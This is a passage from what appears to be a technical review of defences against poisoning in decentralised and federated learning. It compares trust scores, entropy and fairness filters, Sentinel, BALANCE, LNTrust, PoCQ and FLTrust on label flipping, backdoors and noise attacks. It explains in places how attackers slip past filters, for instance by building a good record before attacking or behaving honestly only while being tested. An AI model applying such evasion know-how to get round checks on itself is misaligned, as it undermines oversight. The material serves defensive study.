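Compatibility is one of several checks in the August 2026 method. Agents also exchange reports of who is linked to whom, and an attacker can lie in these. An agent that has just exchanged models with a neighbour knows that the neighbour's report should list it. If the report doesn't, the neighbour loses topology trust. This is the share of a neighbour's reports that have proved consistent, reduced when it has made few reports. An agent rejects neighbours with low topology trust, and any model whose parameter vector has a norm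 more than five times that of its own. It scores the remaining neighbours as 0.4 × compatibility + 0.3 × topology trust + 0.2 × link reliability − 0.1 × communication overhead, and averages the models from the five with the highest scores.

Vaishnav and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated devices, of which 10% to 80% were malicious. The attackers named only one another as neighbours and sent models poisoned with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10. The method gave no weight to poisoned models in any run. In a task with six human activities, its accuracy was 96.0% with 10% attackers and 93.6% with 30%, compared with about 92% for devices that trained alone. Accuracy with plain averaging never exceeded 22%.

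The paper says its method is the only one to match or beat training alone at every share of attackers on both datasets. Its figures contradict this for the six-activity task. With 50% attackers the method reached 88.0%, and with 80% it reached 90.8%, while training alone gave about 92% and 92.7%. Cooperation therefore helped on this task only up to about 30% attackers. On the twelve-activity dataset, the paper reports an advantage throughout.

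The experiment gives little evidence about uncertainty as a defence. The parameters of a trained network are usually much smaller than 1, so noise of standard deviation 10 makes the parameter vector far more than five times as long, and the length check alone would probably have stopped every poisoned model. The attackers' false reports would also have exposed them, since their topology trust fell to 0.01 while honest devices' rose to 0.99. A test of what uncertainty adds would need a subtler attack, such as label flipping by devices that report their neighbours truthfully.

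### Hesitant predictions as a warning

Entropy can also serve as a criterion on ordinary inputs. Sageflow, a server-based design from 2021, computes the average entropy of each model's predictions on data held by the server. It discards models above a threshold, then gives more weight to those with lower losses. This relies on the assumption that poisoning makes a model's predictions less certain. The audit's first measure relies on roughly the opposite assumption, treating confidence as a bad sign, but it uses nonsense inputs.

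The entropy test itself needs no labels, so it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In a ten-class task, a model that gives one class 98% and splits the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.14, whether or not that class is correct. A model that gives every class the same probability has an entropy of 2.30. The test can therefore remove a model ruined by random noise if the noise has made its predictions uncertain, but it will pass a model that has learned flipped labels and predicts them with high confidence. Entropy also doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty that MURMURA distinguishes. A model can have the same high entropy on an O because the image is ambiguous or because its training data contained no Os.

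Sageflow's results varied widely in the benchmark *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023), which tested it on handwritten digits with photographs of house numbers as the server's test data. The attack reduced accuracy by 0.4 points in one setting on MNIST, but by 21 points in another on the USPS dataset of postal digits. These figures are for the entropy filter and the loss weights together. An agent in a decentralised network could at least use its own data, which is of the right kind, for testing, but it would need a threshold that suits models from agents with other data.

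### A gap between groups of people

A model can be accurate on average and still fail one group of people. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) considers attackers who aim for this. They swap a sensitive attribute such as sex or race in their training data, and may also distort their parameter changes to reduce accuracy. The defending server holds real data equal to 1% of the training set's size and generates another 4% artificially, by imitating the distribution of each column in the table and the correlations between columns.

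The server gives each client's model a fairness index. For a yes-or-no prediction $M(x)$, a sensitive attribute with values $a$ and $a'$, and the correct label $y$, the index is

$$F = \bigl|\Pr(M(x)=1 \mid a,\, y=1) - \Pr(M(x)=1 \mid a',\, y=1)\bigr|$$

If a model approves 80% of qualified women and 60% of qualified men, the index is 0.2. The server also trains a reference model on its own data, with weights that remove the statistical link between group and label. The deviation index $V$ is the cosine of the angle between the client's parameter change and the reference model's, or zero if the two point in opposing directions. Despite its name, a high value is good. The trust score is then

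$$T = V\,e^{-\tau F}$$

The server averages all models whose trust score exceeds a threshold, giving them equal weights. The constant $\tau$ sets the penalty for unfairness. With $\tau = 5$, a gap of 0.2 would reduce the trust score to 37% of $V$.

One test used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, with race as the sensitive attribute. A fifth of the clients were malicious. In the split attack, some of them swapped the attribute and others distorted their parameters. The table gives the final model's accuracy in per cent and its gap $F$, with heterogeneous data.

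| Defence | No attack | Swapped attribute | Split attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 65.5 / 0.152 | 64.9 / 0.409 | 54.6 / 0.034 |
| Median | 65.7 / 0.194 | 65.4 / 0.139 | 65.3 / 0.258 |
| FLTrust with a fairness filter | 64.2 / 0.167 | 63.8 / 0.154 | 63.7 / 0.239 |
| GuardFed | 66.1 / 0.047 | 65.2 / 0.004 | 65.8 / 0.055 |

Under plain averaging, swapping the attribute lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points but widened the gap from 0.152 to 0.409. A filter based on the average loss would probably not have detected this. GuardFed kept the gap at 0.055 or less in all three columns. The exact size of the gap is less informative, because for both GuardFed and the median it was smaller with swapped attributes than with no attack, which looks like chance.

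A model can score well on this criterion by treating everyone equally badly. Under the split attack, the plain average has a gap of only 0.034, yet its model is barely more accurate than random guessing. Li, Zhou and colleagues therefore ignore the gap of any COMPAS model with an accuracy below 60%. This is also a good reason for the bi-level problem to put loss first, so that a low $G$ cannot make up for a high loss.

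### If a peer measured fairness

Without a server, each agent would have to compute the index from its own data, and the index needs more data than one might expect. Suppose an agent has 100 test examples, and the 50 with a positive label consist of 10 from a minority group and 40 from the majority. A model that gets 60% of the positives right in both groups has no real gap, but chance alone would typically produce a measured gap of about 0.14, which is larger than any value in GuardFed's row of the table. An agent with no positive examples from one group could not compute the index at all.

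Comparing every model with the agent's own on the same examples, as FedCB2O does for classes, would cancel part of this error. COMPAS contains thousands of records, so GuardFed's 1% is several dozen people. Artificial data would not help much, because records generated from those people add no new information about the group they belong to. A server can at least try to collect a representative sample, but a clinic or a phone has to use the data it already has, which may not be representative.

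The reference model would change too, because each peer would train its own on a different population. A server uses a single reference to make one decision about each client, but peers could disagree about the same model, and each might be right for its own population. However, nobody would have to trust a central server, and an attacker who corrupted one agent's test data would distort only that agent's scores.

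### Honest models that look guilty

Each criterion can condemn a benign model that happens to share the supposed symptom of poisoning.

| Criterion | Supposed symptom of poisoning | Data the agent needs | Benign model that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy on nonsense | Confident answers to meaningless inputs | Invented inputs | One trained mostly on a single class |
| Stability under noise | Predictions that change when features do | One input, real or invented | One with unusually small internal features |
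| Activation kurtosis | A few extremely active neurons | A few unlabelled examples | One with highly specialised neurons |
| Epistemic uncertainty | Little evidence about the agent's examples | Unlabelled examples (labels for the accuracy term) | One trained well on another kind of data |
| Prediction entropy | Hesitation on ordinary inputs | Unlabelled examples | One that recognises real ambiguity |
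| Fairness index | Unequal treatment of groups | Labelled examples with group membership | One from a place where a group is rare |

Some of these cases are likely to be common. In the default setting of Fang and colleagues, 80% of each agent's digits come from one class. If a model trained on such data outputs the class frequencies it has learned when given nonsense inputs, its entropy anomaly is 0.47, compared with 0 for a model trained on balanced data. Pan and Tang concede that their audit cannot distinguish unusual honest models from malicious ones beyond some degree of heterogeneity.

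The stability measure can give different scores to two models that behave identically. Halving a model's internal features and doubling its output weights changes none of its answers, but noise of a given size then disturbs its output twice as much. For small disturbances, this makes the divergence about four times as high. With $\kappa = 5$, a divergence of 0.02 becomes 0.08, and the score falls from 0.90 to 0.67. An attacker can do the reverse to make his model look more stable.

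The criteria would also give conflicting results for the same model. A model that is confident about everything passes Sageflow's entropy filter and MURMURA's uncertainty test but fails the audit's nonsense test, while one that is cautious about everything fails the first two and passes the third. There is no general way to decide which result is right, because an attacker who plants a strong trigger leaves different traces from one who sends noise or swaps a sensitive attribute.

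The label-flipping attack on capital O leaves almost none of these traces. The model's predictions on ordinary characters are confident, it was trained on plenty of data and it contains no trigger. The task also involves no groups of people. Accuracy could expose the attack, but mislabelling one class in 47 lowers accuracy by at most about two points. An agent that relied on the criteria in the table would probably include the poisoned model in its average, although FedCB2O was built to reject it. FedCB2O, in turn, could accept a backdoored model that the audit catches.

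## Trust scores that combine signals, remember and share evidence

A robustness criterion scores one received model at one moment. A trust score can draw on several tests of the same model, the peer's past results, or other agents' findings. DeFTA's scores and Pan and Tang's audit records are simple examples that use past results. The extra evidence can expose an attacker whom a single test would miss, but it can also help him, for instance when a good record protects him after he turns malicious.

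### Sentinel: three tests in a row

*Sentinel* (Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2023) applies three checks in sequence. The agent first computes the cosine similarity between its own model and the received one, layer by layer, and discards the received model if the average is too low. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. This check takes little compute and reduces the number of models the agent has to run on data.

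The agent then measures the loss of each remaining model on a sample of its validation data. It averages the losses of each peer over all rounds so far, and compares the result $\bar l_j$ with its own average loss $\bar l_i$ to get a weight:

$$w_j = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(\bar l_j - \bar l_i,\ 0)}{\bar l_i}\right)$$

Weights below a threshold become zero. Finally, if a layer of the received model has a larger norm than the same layer of the agent's own model, the agent scales it down to match, so that an attacker gains nothing by scaling up his parameters. The paper's pseudocode inverts the ratio of the two norms, which would leave oversized layers unchanged and shrink small ones further, so implementations of Sentinel should follow the text.

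Dividing by the agent's own loss makes the filter stricter as the agent learns. In the earlier example with 47 classes, the poisoned model's loss was 0.064 higher than a good model's. Sentinel gives the poisoned model 81% of full weight if the agent's own loss is 0.30, but only 12% if it is 0.03. With ten classes, the same fault raises the loss by 0.30, so the weight is 37% even when the agent's own loss is 0.30. Sentinel should therefore do best on tasks that have few classes and are easy to learn. A model whose average loss is no higher than the agent's own still gets full weight, so an attacker with plenty of data can pass this check, as with other loss filters.

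Feng and colleagues tested Sentinel with ten agents, all linked to one another, on three image datasets with ten classes each, and on tweets and purchase records. One, five or eight agents were malicious. When all agents had similar data, Sentinel performed about as well as the other defences or better against noise, label flipping and backdoors. When eight attackers assigned random labels to their data, it was the only defence that kept its normal performance.

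Heterogeneous data reduced its performance even without an attack. The table gives F1 scores on the three image datasets. F1 measures classification quality, and a score of 1 is perfect.

| Rule, heterogeneous data, no attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Krum | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| FLTrust | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
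| Sentinel | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.45 |

Feng and colleagues attribute the loss to the filtering of honest models. The table supports this explanation, since the trimmed mean, which never rejects a whole model, loses almost nothing. Sentinel also did particularly badly against label flipping when data were heterogeneous.

Running the tests in sequence compounds such mistakes. If the similarity check and the loss check each rejected 10% of benign models independently, the agent would lose 19% of them. Vaishnav and colleagues add up the signals instead, which avoids this problem but lets a reliable connection make up for a suspicious model.

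### BALANCE: distance without a loss

BALANCE, the design of Fang and colleagues, takes the opposite approach and uses a single signal that needs no data at all. The agent accepts a model if it lies close enough to its own:

$$\lVert \theta_j - \theta_i \rVert \le \gamma\, e^{-\kappa t/T}\, \lVert \theta_i \rVert$$

Here $t$ is the current round and $T$ the total number of rounds. With the published settings, $\gamma = 0.3$ and $\kappa = 1$, the permitted distance falls from 30% to 11% of the length of the agent's own model. The agent then averages the accepted models with equal weights.

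This rule comes with a convergence theorem that doesn't limit the number of malicious neighbours, provided the benign agents remain connected without them. For strongly convex losses and agents with similar data, the expected loss of each benign agent approaches the minimum to within a fixed margin. Part of that margin is the damage that accepted models can do:

$$\frac{2\gamma\rho\psi(1-a)}{\mu\eta}$$

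The constant $a$ is the weight the agent gives its own model, $\eta$ is the step size of its training, $\mu$ measures how strongly the loss curves, and $\rho$ and $\psi$ are upper limits on the gradient and on the length of the model. A stricter limit $\gamma$ reduces the damage, but the term disappears when $a = 1$, where the agent ignores all its neighbours. The theorem therefore limits the harm cooperation can do but doesn't show that cooperation helps. For nonconvex losses, Fang and colleagues prove the weaker result that the agent gets near a point where the gradient is zero.

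A model can be close to the agent's own and contain a serious fault. Suppose an attacker copies the agent's 47-class model and swaps the output weights for O and zero. The copy then classifies as zero every O that the original recognised, and vice versa. If the final layer accounts for a tenth of the model's squared length, and its 47 sets of weights are equally long and at right angles to each other, the swap moves the model by only 9% of its length. BALANCE would accept the copy even in the last round, but the fault would show immediately in its class-wise losses.

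### LNTrust: a trust function learned from labels

Sentinel and BALANCE use fixed formulas to turn evidence into trust. In *Learned Neighbor Trust for Collaborative Deployment in Model-Agnostic Decentralized Learning*, Lanier, Ge and colleagues (May 2026) proposed LNTrust, in which each agent learns its own formula. LNTrust applies to a different kind of cooperation, in which agents exchange predictions instead of models. An agent sends inputs to its neighbours and receives class probabilities, which it uses to label extra training data. After training, it combines its neighbours' predictions with its own.

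To decide whom to trust, the agent sends its neighbours held-out images whose labels it knows. It summarises each neighbour in six numbers. Two measure accuracy, one averaged equally over the classes and the other weighted by how common each class is in the agent's data. Two compare the class distributions of the agent and the neighbour, one measures how specialised the neighbour is, and the last is the neighbour's number of links. A small neural network turns these numbers into a score, and the scores determine weights that add up to 1. The agent trains this network so that the weighted combination of predictions fits the held-out labels as well as possible. It tests its neighbours again and retrains the network at regular intervals.

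On CIFAR-10, Lanier and colleagues tested 50 agents with heterogeneous data and about four neighbours each. Agents that trained alone reached 79.1% accuracy. Fitting one free weight per neighbour to the held-out labels gave 81.2%, and the learned trust function gave 86.5%. The trust function's six numbers evidently help the agent generalise from a few labels, whereas free weights overfit to them.

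An agent cannot train on the labelled examples it holds out, so Lanier and colleagues removed a corresponding part of each agent's training data. Without extra training on neighbours' predictions, the agent's own model then became weaker than one trained alone, but the combined predictions more than made up for this.

Their theorem also suggests that a guarantee would need many labels. With $m$ held-out examples and $N$ predictors, including the agent's own, it says that the expected loss of the fitted combination exceeds that of the best possible one by at most

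$$\frac{4}{\epsilon}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{m}}$$

plus some further terms, where the loss is capped at $\ln(1/\epsilon)$. With five predictors and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the cap is 2.3, and the bound exceeds it until the agent has about 970 held-out examples. Below that number, the guarantee is empty, even though the method works in practice.

The experiments included neighbours with unsuitable data or weak networks, but Lanier and colleagues left attackers to future work. LNTrust measures each neighbour's accuracy on every class, which would reveal a flipped class, but then reduces these results to two averages. If a neighbour gets one of 47 classes entirely wrong, its accuracy averaged equally across classes falls by about two percentage points. The number of links a neighbour has could also mislead the trust function. In the CIFAR-10 test, the best-connected agents had the most powerful networks,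 so agents could learn to trust well-connected neighbours. Syros and colleagues found that attackers did the most damage from the best-connected positions.

### How a good record delays the response

An agent that tests peers on a few examples gets noisy results, and averaging over several rounds makes them more reliable. The usual method is a moving average, like the records in FedCB2O. With $r$ for the result of the latest test and $\beta$ for the share of the old trust score $T$ that the agent keeps, the rule is

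$$T \leftarrow \beta\,T + (1-\beta)\,r$$

*PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) uses this rule with $\beta = 0.9$. The result is $+1$ if the network accepts an agent's contribution and $-1$ if it rejects it. Agents start with a score of 0.5, and the network suspends them if their score falls below 0.1.

If a new agent's contributions all fail, its score falls from 0.5 to 0.35, 0.22 and then 0.09, so it is suspended after three rejections. An agent with a perfect record starts at 1 and is suspended after six, as its score falls to 0.80, 0.62, 0.46, 0.31, 0.18 and then 0.06. The table shows the same calculation for other values of $\beta$, and the share of random test error that remains in the score if errors in different rounds are independent.

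| $\beta$ | Random error remaining | Rejections to suspend a new agent | Rejections to suspend a fully trusted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 23% | 3 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 16% | 7 | 12 |

A longer memory protects honest agents from bad luck, but it also lets an attacker build up trust before attacking. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) sets its basic $\beta$ at 0.95 and aims for trust that grows slowly and falls quickly. A moving average with a constant $\beta$ responds to good and bad results at the same rate, so this asymmetry requires changing $\beta$ after a bad result or adding a separate penalty.

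Sentinel's memory is even longer, because it gives all past losses equal weight. Suppose the agent's own loss is steady at 0.30 and a peer has matched it for nine rounds. In the tenth round, the peer sends a model that just guesses among ten classes and has a loss of 2.30. The peer's average loss rises to only 0.50, so the bad model gets 51% of full weight. If Sentinel used only the latest loss, the model would get about 0.1%. The loss check is nearly useless in this case, though the similarity check might still reject the model.

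The delay matters less if the agent also tests the current model. In PoCQ, a trusted agent's poisoned contribution still has to pass that round's tests, and the agent's record only affects how much the contribution counts if it passes. LNTrust is more exposed because its weights stay the same between tests. A malicious neighbour that can tell when a test is taking place could answer honestly during the test and dishonestly afterwards.

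*Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow* (2025) shows the delay in a simulation with 85 honest and 15 malicious agents. The two groups' reputations grew equally fast until the eighth round, by which time the system had identified 12 of the attackers. Some attackers later regained their reputation for a while because the system missed some of their attacks. The honest agents together earned 8.38 times as much reward as the attackers, but there were 5.7 times as many of them, so an honest agent earned only about 1.5 times as much as an attacker on average.

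### PoCQ: evidence that others can recompute

If agents share their trust scores, each can learn from tests it did not perform, but an attacker can damage an honest agent's reputation with false reports. Abed and colleagues object to earlier designs in which validators report how accurate a model is on their private data, because nobody else can check such a report. Their PoCQ, proposed in June 2026, takes its evidence from the contributions themselves and requires validators to publish the measurements behind their verdicts.

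Unlike in the designs above, all agents in PoCQ share one model, although no central server maintains it. In each round, every agent trains the current model and computes its update, the change in parameters. A lottery that favours agents with good reputations picks the agent that averages the accepted updates. The agents keep their records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that makes later changes to entries detectable.

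Before anyone reveals an update, each agent publishes a digital fingerprint of its own and the length of the update in each layer. The model in the experiments has four layers of weights, so four numbers summarise about 1.66 million parameters. The fingerprint prevents an agent from changing its update after seeing the others. The agent then sends the full update to four to six validators, whom the ledger assigns in a way that nobody can influence. A validator compares this update with the others it holds, including its own, using two trust metrics:

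1. **Magnitude.** The validator divides the length of the update in each layer by the median length among the others. It rejects the update if at least two of the four ratios lie outside the range from 0.1 to 2.5.
2. **Direction.** It computes the cosine between the update and the median of the others, taken parameter by parameter. It rejects the update if the cosine is below $-0.1$, which means that the update points somewhat against the rest.

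The validator publishes its vote with the ratios and the cosine. The network accepts an update if more than half of the votes, weighted by the validators' reputations, are in favour.

Any agent can recompute the ratios because the lengths are public. The network permanently removes a validator that votes against an update its own published evidence supports. The cosine is harder to check because it requires the full updates, so an agent whose update has been rejected can challenge the vote. The validator must then reveal the updates it used, and the fingerprints show whether it has altered them. If the published cosine was false, the validator faces permanent removal. To discourage frivolous challenges, an agent that loses one loses reputation.

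This procedure protects honest agents from false accusations but does less against false approvals. Only an agent whose update was rejected can challenge a vote, so no one could demand proof if a malicious validator approved an accomplice's reversed update and published an invented cosine. The attackers would still need a majority in the committee. If assignment is random and reputations are equal, 4 attackers in a network of 20 would have a majority at most 1% of the time, but 8 would have one 9% to 24% of the time, depending on the committee's size. Abed and colleagues did not test this attack.

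### What PoCQ stopped and what it let through

Abed and colleagues tested PoCQ against five poisoning attacks on images of colon tissue in nine classes, with 20 agents, 4 of them malicious, for 50 rounds. The first attack adds random noise, and the second reverses the sign of the update. The other three are designed to resemble benign updates. LIE shifts the average benign update by an amount that stays within the usual spread. Min-Max shifts it as far as possible while keeping the result no further from any benign update than the two most distant benign updates are from each other. The Fang attack maximises the damage against an assumed averaging rule. In these three attacks, the attackers could see all benign updates, which PoCQ would not normally allow. The table gives the results for heterogeneous data.

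| Attack | Poisoned updates excluded | Benign updates excluded | Accuracy with PoCQ | Accuracy with plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 93% | 0.3% | 76.8% | 74.7% |
| Reversed sign | 91% | 0.0% | 77.2% | 67.9% |
| LIE | 0% | 0.1% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Min-Max | 5% | 0.7% | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Fang | 8% | 4.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |

PoCQ stopped the two crude attacks and missed nearly all of the others. The paper's main result is a 49% improvement in precision, the share of excluded updates that were poisoned, over the better of two rival blockchain designs. Precision is a reasonable measure of how well PoCQ avoids excluding honest agents, but it doesn't count the poisoned updates that get through, which were about 61% of the total. LIE updates even looked more trustworthy than honest ones, with an average cosine of 0.69 against 0.23. They did little harm in this test, since plain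 averaging was just as accurate under attack, but that might change with more attackers.

The five attacks did not include a backdoor or targeted label flipping. PoCQ's cosine limit of $-0.1$ seems unlikely to stop either, because an attacker whose data are mostly clean sends an update that points in broadly the right direction.

PoCQ did much better against the two attacks on the consensus layer, where agents validate and credit each other's work. In the first attack, 3, 6 or 9 of the 20 agents voted against every update they judged. PoCQ removed all of them and no honest agents, and accuracy stayed between 75.8% and 76.8%. These attackers were easy to detect because they published honest measurements that contradicted their votes. In the second attack, four agents tried to get credit without training. PoCQ caught all four when they copied another agent's update or resent one of their own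 exactly, because the update's fingerprint was already on the ledger. It caught two when they slightly altered an old update of their own, and none when they altered another agent's current update. The altered copies did no measurable harm to the shared model.

PoCQ makes its evidence public but depends on an honest majority. It reached 77.6% accuracy when 8 of 20 agents reversed their updates, but only 13.2% when 10 did, because the attackers pulled the median to their side and validators rejected 96% of honest updates. CB2O does not need an honest majority, but its agents rely on private scores that others can't verify. With a public labelled dataset, the test would not depend on the majority and others could check it. Abed and colleagues cite a design that uses such a dataset, but hospitals may be unable to publish suitable records.

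### Excluding a peer or reducing its weight

An agent can use trust scores to reject peers that score below a threshold or to give lower-scoring peers less weight. FLTrust does both. In its original form, a server computes its own update by training on a small clean dataset, then scores each client's update by its cosine similarity to that update. Negative scores become zero, so the server ignores those clients. It rescales the remaining updates to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by score.

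In October 2026, *Federated Art Chase* reported FLTrust's trust scores from its experiments with ten clients and ten kinds of picture. Honest clients averaged 0.38 to 0.43, and malicious ones 0.16 to 0.29. The scores separated the two groups, but no client's score ever fell to zero, so FLTrust never excluded anyone.

| Attack and malicious clients | Average score, honest / malicious | Malicious share of the average, plain / FLTrust | Attack success rate, plain / FLTrust |
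|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, 3 of 10 | 0.41 / 0.23 | 34% / 19% | 12.6% / 0.8% |
| Backdoor, 3 of 10 | 0.42 / 0.22 | 34% / 18% | 21.9% / 1.8% |
| Backdoor, 5 of 10 | 0.43 / 0.16 | 50% / 27% | 31.3% / 4.0% |
| Backdoor, 10 of 10 | – / 0.25 | 100% / 100% | 54.7% / 50.2% |

The malicious clients' trust scores stayed positive because 80% of each backdoor attacker's data were clean. Most of each attacker's update was useful and agreed with the reference, and the backdoor was a smaller part of it. FLTrust multiplies the whole update by one number, so it cannot separate the backdoor from the useful part. A scaled-down backdoor therefore entered the shared model in every round. With five malicious clients, the attack success rate was 3.0% after 40 rounds and 4.0% after 50, and it was still rising.

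Down-weighting nevertheless worked better than the weights alone would suggest. FLTrust roughly halved the attackers' share of the average but cut the backdoor's success by about 90%. *Federated Art Chase* attributes part of this difference to the limit on the length of updates. Another likely reason is that a weak backdoor often fails to change the prediction, since the target class has to score higher than the correct one.

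A threshold of about 0.33 would have separated the group averages and might have stopped the backdoor completely. But individual scores vary more than averages, so the threshold could also have excluded honest clients in some rounds. Each result comes from a single run, the attackers did not try to raise their scores, and the server's clean data came from the same source as the test pictures. A defender in another setting would have to guess the threshold.

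The serverless version of FLTrust that Fang and colleagues tested lacks the clean reference and the graded weights. Each agent compares whole models with its own, accepts every model whose cosine similarity to its own is positive, and averages those equally after adjusting their lengths. Models that start from the same parameters usually have a positive cosine similarity, so this version probably excludes very few. That may help explain why a backdoor reached a 99% success rate against it, although the images and the attack also differed.

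An attacker can make up for a reduced weight by using more identities. At the scores measured for the backdoor with three malicious clients, he would need about twice as many to regain his share. A larger dataset may also help him. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) weights each model by the sender's reputation multiplied by the size of its dataset. The attackers in the FedCB2O test had 1,200 images against 500 for a benign agent, so under this rule they would match a benign agent's weight with 42% of its reputation. Neither method works against complete exclusion, because an excluded model has zero weight.

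But wrongly excluding an agent does more harm than wrongly reducing its weight, and it can also help the remaining attackers. In one PoCQ test, six agents made false accusations while four others used the Fang attack to poison the model. PoCQ correctly removed the six accusers, but it also suspended four honest agents and kept the four poisoners. The poisoners' share of the active network rose from 20% to 40%, and accuracy fell to 67.7%.

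PoCQ limits this harm by matching the penalty to the evidence. It removes agents permanently only when the ledger proves misconduct. It suspends agents with low reputations for 5 rounds, then for 10, 20 and 40 if their reputations drop again. Each time they return, their score is reset to 0.5. Across the five poisoning tests with heterogeneous data, PoCQ suspended 4 of 80 honest agents and 8 of 20 attackers at least once. The two rival designs each caught 12 attackers, but excluded 25 and 42 honest agents.

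## What the filters assume about benign agents' data

An agent that tests received models on its own data can only find what those data reveal. FedCB2O scores a model on the class where it does worst compared with the agent's own model, so it needs all of the following:

1. The agent's examples have correct labels.
2. They include examples of whatever the attacker targets.
3. There are enough of them to measure the loss in each class.
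4. Other benign agents have similar data.
5. The agent's own model is a fair standard of comparison.

Other filters need only some of these. For example, entropy tests don't need labels, and BALANCE compares parameters without using any data. But even BALANCE works only if benign agents have similar models, which usually means their data are similar too.

### Correct labels

An agent's labels can be wrong through honest mistakes or outside tampering. FedCB2O handles a few flipped labels well. Suppose an agent has two capital Os for validation, and one is labelled zero. The poisoned model classifies that image as zero, which matches the label and lowers the model's loss in class zero. But the criterion uses only the worst class, so the other O still exposes the fault. However, if all the agent's Os are labelled zero, in training as well as validation, the agent learns to read Os as zeros,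 benign models appear to fail on class zero, and the agent prefers the attacker's model.

Random mistakes do a different kind of harm, because a good model gives a wrong label a very low probability, and the loss then depends heavily on how low. If one benign model gives the wrong label a probability of 1% and another gives it 0.1%, their losses on that image are 4.6 and 6.9. In a class with two images, this difference alone puts their class-wise losses 1.15 apart. An agent with 100 validation images and a 1% error rate has one mislabelled image on average.

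### Examples of the attacked class

In the FedCB2O experiment, García Trillos and colleagues drew each benign agent's 100 validation images at random, about two for each of the 47 classes, so some classes would have had none. If all classes are equally common, the chance that a given class is absent is

$$\left(\frac{46}{47}\right)^{100} \approx 0.12$$

An agent therefore has no images of five or six classes on average, and only one image each of about twelve others. About four of the 35 benign agents in a cluster would have had no capital O in their validation data, so they could not have detected the attack.

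If a class is absent from an agent's validation images, its class-wise loss is undefined and the agent has to leave it out of the maximum. A model that fails only on that class then looks as good as any other. In this experiment, the agent would still have had eight or nine Os among its training images, and training on them would gradually remove the fault. An agent with no Os at all lacks that protection too. In Pan and Tang's contagion model, its local training does not remove this fault ($r_i = 0$), so it can pass the fault on to agents that do need to read Os.

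An agent can avoid accidentally leaving classes out of its validation set by choosing two images from each class, which takes 94 images. Lanier and colleagues do something similar in LNTrust, where the held-out examples match the agent's own class distribution. With random selection, an agent would need about 320 images for a 95% chance of covering every class, which would leave only 180 of its 500 for training. Neither method helps a clinic that has never seen a case of the disease in question.

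### Enough examples of every class

Two images per class also give a poor estimate of the class-wise loss. Because FedCB2O takes the maximum over all classes, these random errors penalise benign models. Suppose a peer's model is exactly as good as the agent's own in every class, but its loss on any one image differs from the agent's by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over two images reduces the standard deviation to 0.71. The largest of 47 such errors is typically 2.2 standard deviations above zero, so the agent measures $G_j$ as about 1.6 when its true value is 0.

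The penalty varies by chance between peers, so it doesn't cancel out in the weights as an equal penalty would. With $\alpha = 10$, an extra 0.1 in $G_j$ cuts a model's weight to 37% of what it would otherwise be. The table shows roughly what happens when an agent downloads 20 equally good benign models, assuming independent, normally distributed errors.

| Validation images per class | Images needed for 47 classes | Typical measured $G_j$ | Largest weight | Three largest weights together |
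|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94 | 1.6 | 55% | 85% |
| 8 | 376 | 0.8 | 30% | 55% |
| 32 | 1,504 | 0.4 | 15% | 35% |
| Unlimited | – | 0 | 5% | 15% |

With two images per class, more than half of the average comes from the one model that happened to suit the validation images best. The agent downloads 20 good models but uses only about three of them. Real weights would be somewhat more even, because ambiguous images are hard for every model and so add error to all of them. Halving $\alpha$ to 5 would even out the weights as much as using four times as many images, but it would also give poisoned models more weight, and the convergence theorem requires a large $\alpha$.

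The noise can also hide a mild fault. The mildly poisoned model from the earlier example gives the correct label a probability of 49% in its bad class. With exact losses, it had a $G_j$ of 0.49 and kept 0.7% of a good model's weight. With two images per class, most models measure well above 0.49 in some class by chance, and the poisoned model would keep roughly 80% of a good model's weight. A severe fault, such as an extra loss of 3.0, still stands out if the agent has an O to test it on.

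### Benign peers that look like attackers

More images would not help if benign agents have different data. Suppose an agent's own model gives the correct label a probability of 80% in every class. A label flipper sends it a model that is just as good in all other classes but gives the label O only 4% on pictures of Os. An honest peer that has never had an O in its data also sends a model. Because O was never the correct label in training, this model has learned to predict it very rarely, and may also give it 4% on pictures of Os. Both models would then have a loss of 3.22 on Os, compared with 0.22 for the agent's own, so both would get a $G_j$ of 3.0 and practically no weight.

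The class-wise loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, not on how the other 96% is split among the wrong labels. Checking that split would not help much here, because a model that has not learned the letter O will probably classify it as a zero, just as the attacker intends. The split would be more informative if the attacker relabelled the letter A as a seven, since a benign model would be less likely to make that mistake.

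Excluding the honest peer's model is partly justified, because averaging it in would make the agent worse at reading Os. But other agents treat the honest peer as malicious, and with no Os in its own data, it cannot detect the real attacker.

Such cases would be the norm in the harsher test that Fang and colleagues used for BALANCE, where each agent has digits from only three of ten classes. There are 120 ways to choose three classes from ten, so if the choice is random, only one peer in 120 has the same three as a given agent. At the start of training, nearly every honest peer would fail on at least one of the agent's classes. Agents using FedCB2O might then never start cooperating.

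Bakshi, Ghasvarianjahromi and colleagues (2024), in *VALID*, found a milder version of the problem in UBAR. They divided 20 agents into two groups and gave them images of handwritten digits. Agents in one group rotated the images of four of the digits 0 to 4 by 90 degrees, and agents in the other group did the same with four of the digits 5 to 9. Even without an attacker, UBAR and a rule based on the median did worse than averaging all neighbours' models. Bakshi and colleagues explain that an agent using UBAR cannot tell whether a model has a high loss because of an attack or because its sender has different data.

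### Clusters as a partial answer

Assuming that agents fall into clusters helps, because a benign agent then has to resemble only the others in its own cluster. Carrillo and colleagues, whose FedCBO depends on the same assumption, argue that no single model is likely to serve everyone well. Their example of clusters is groups of users who like different kinds of films.

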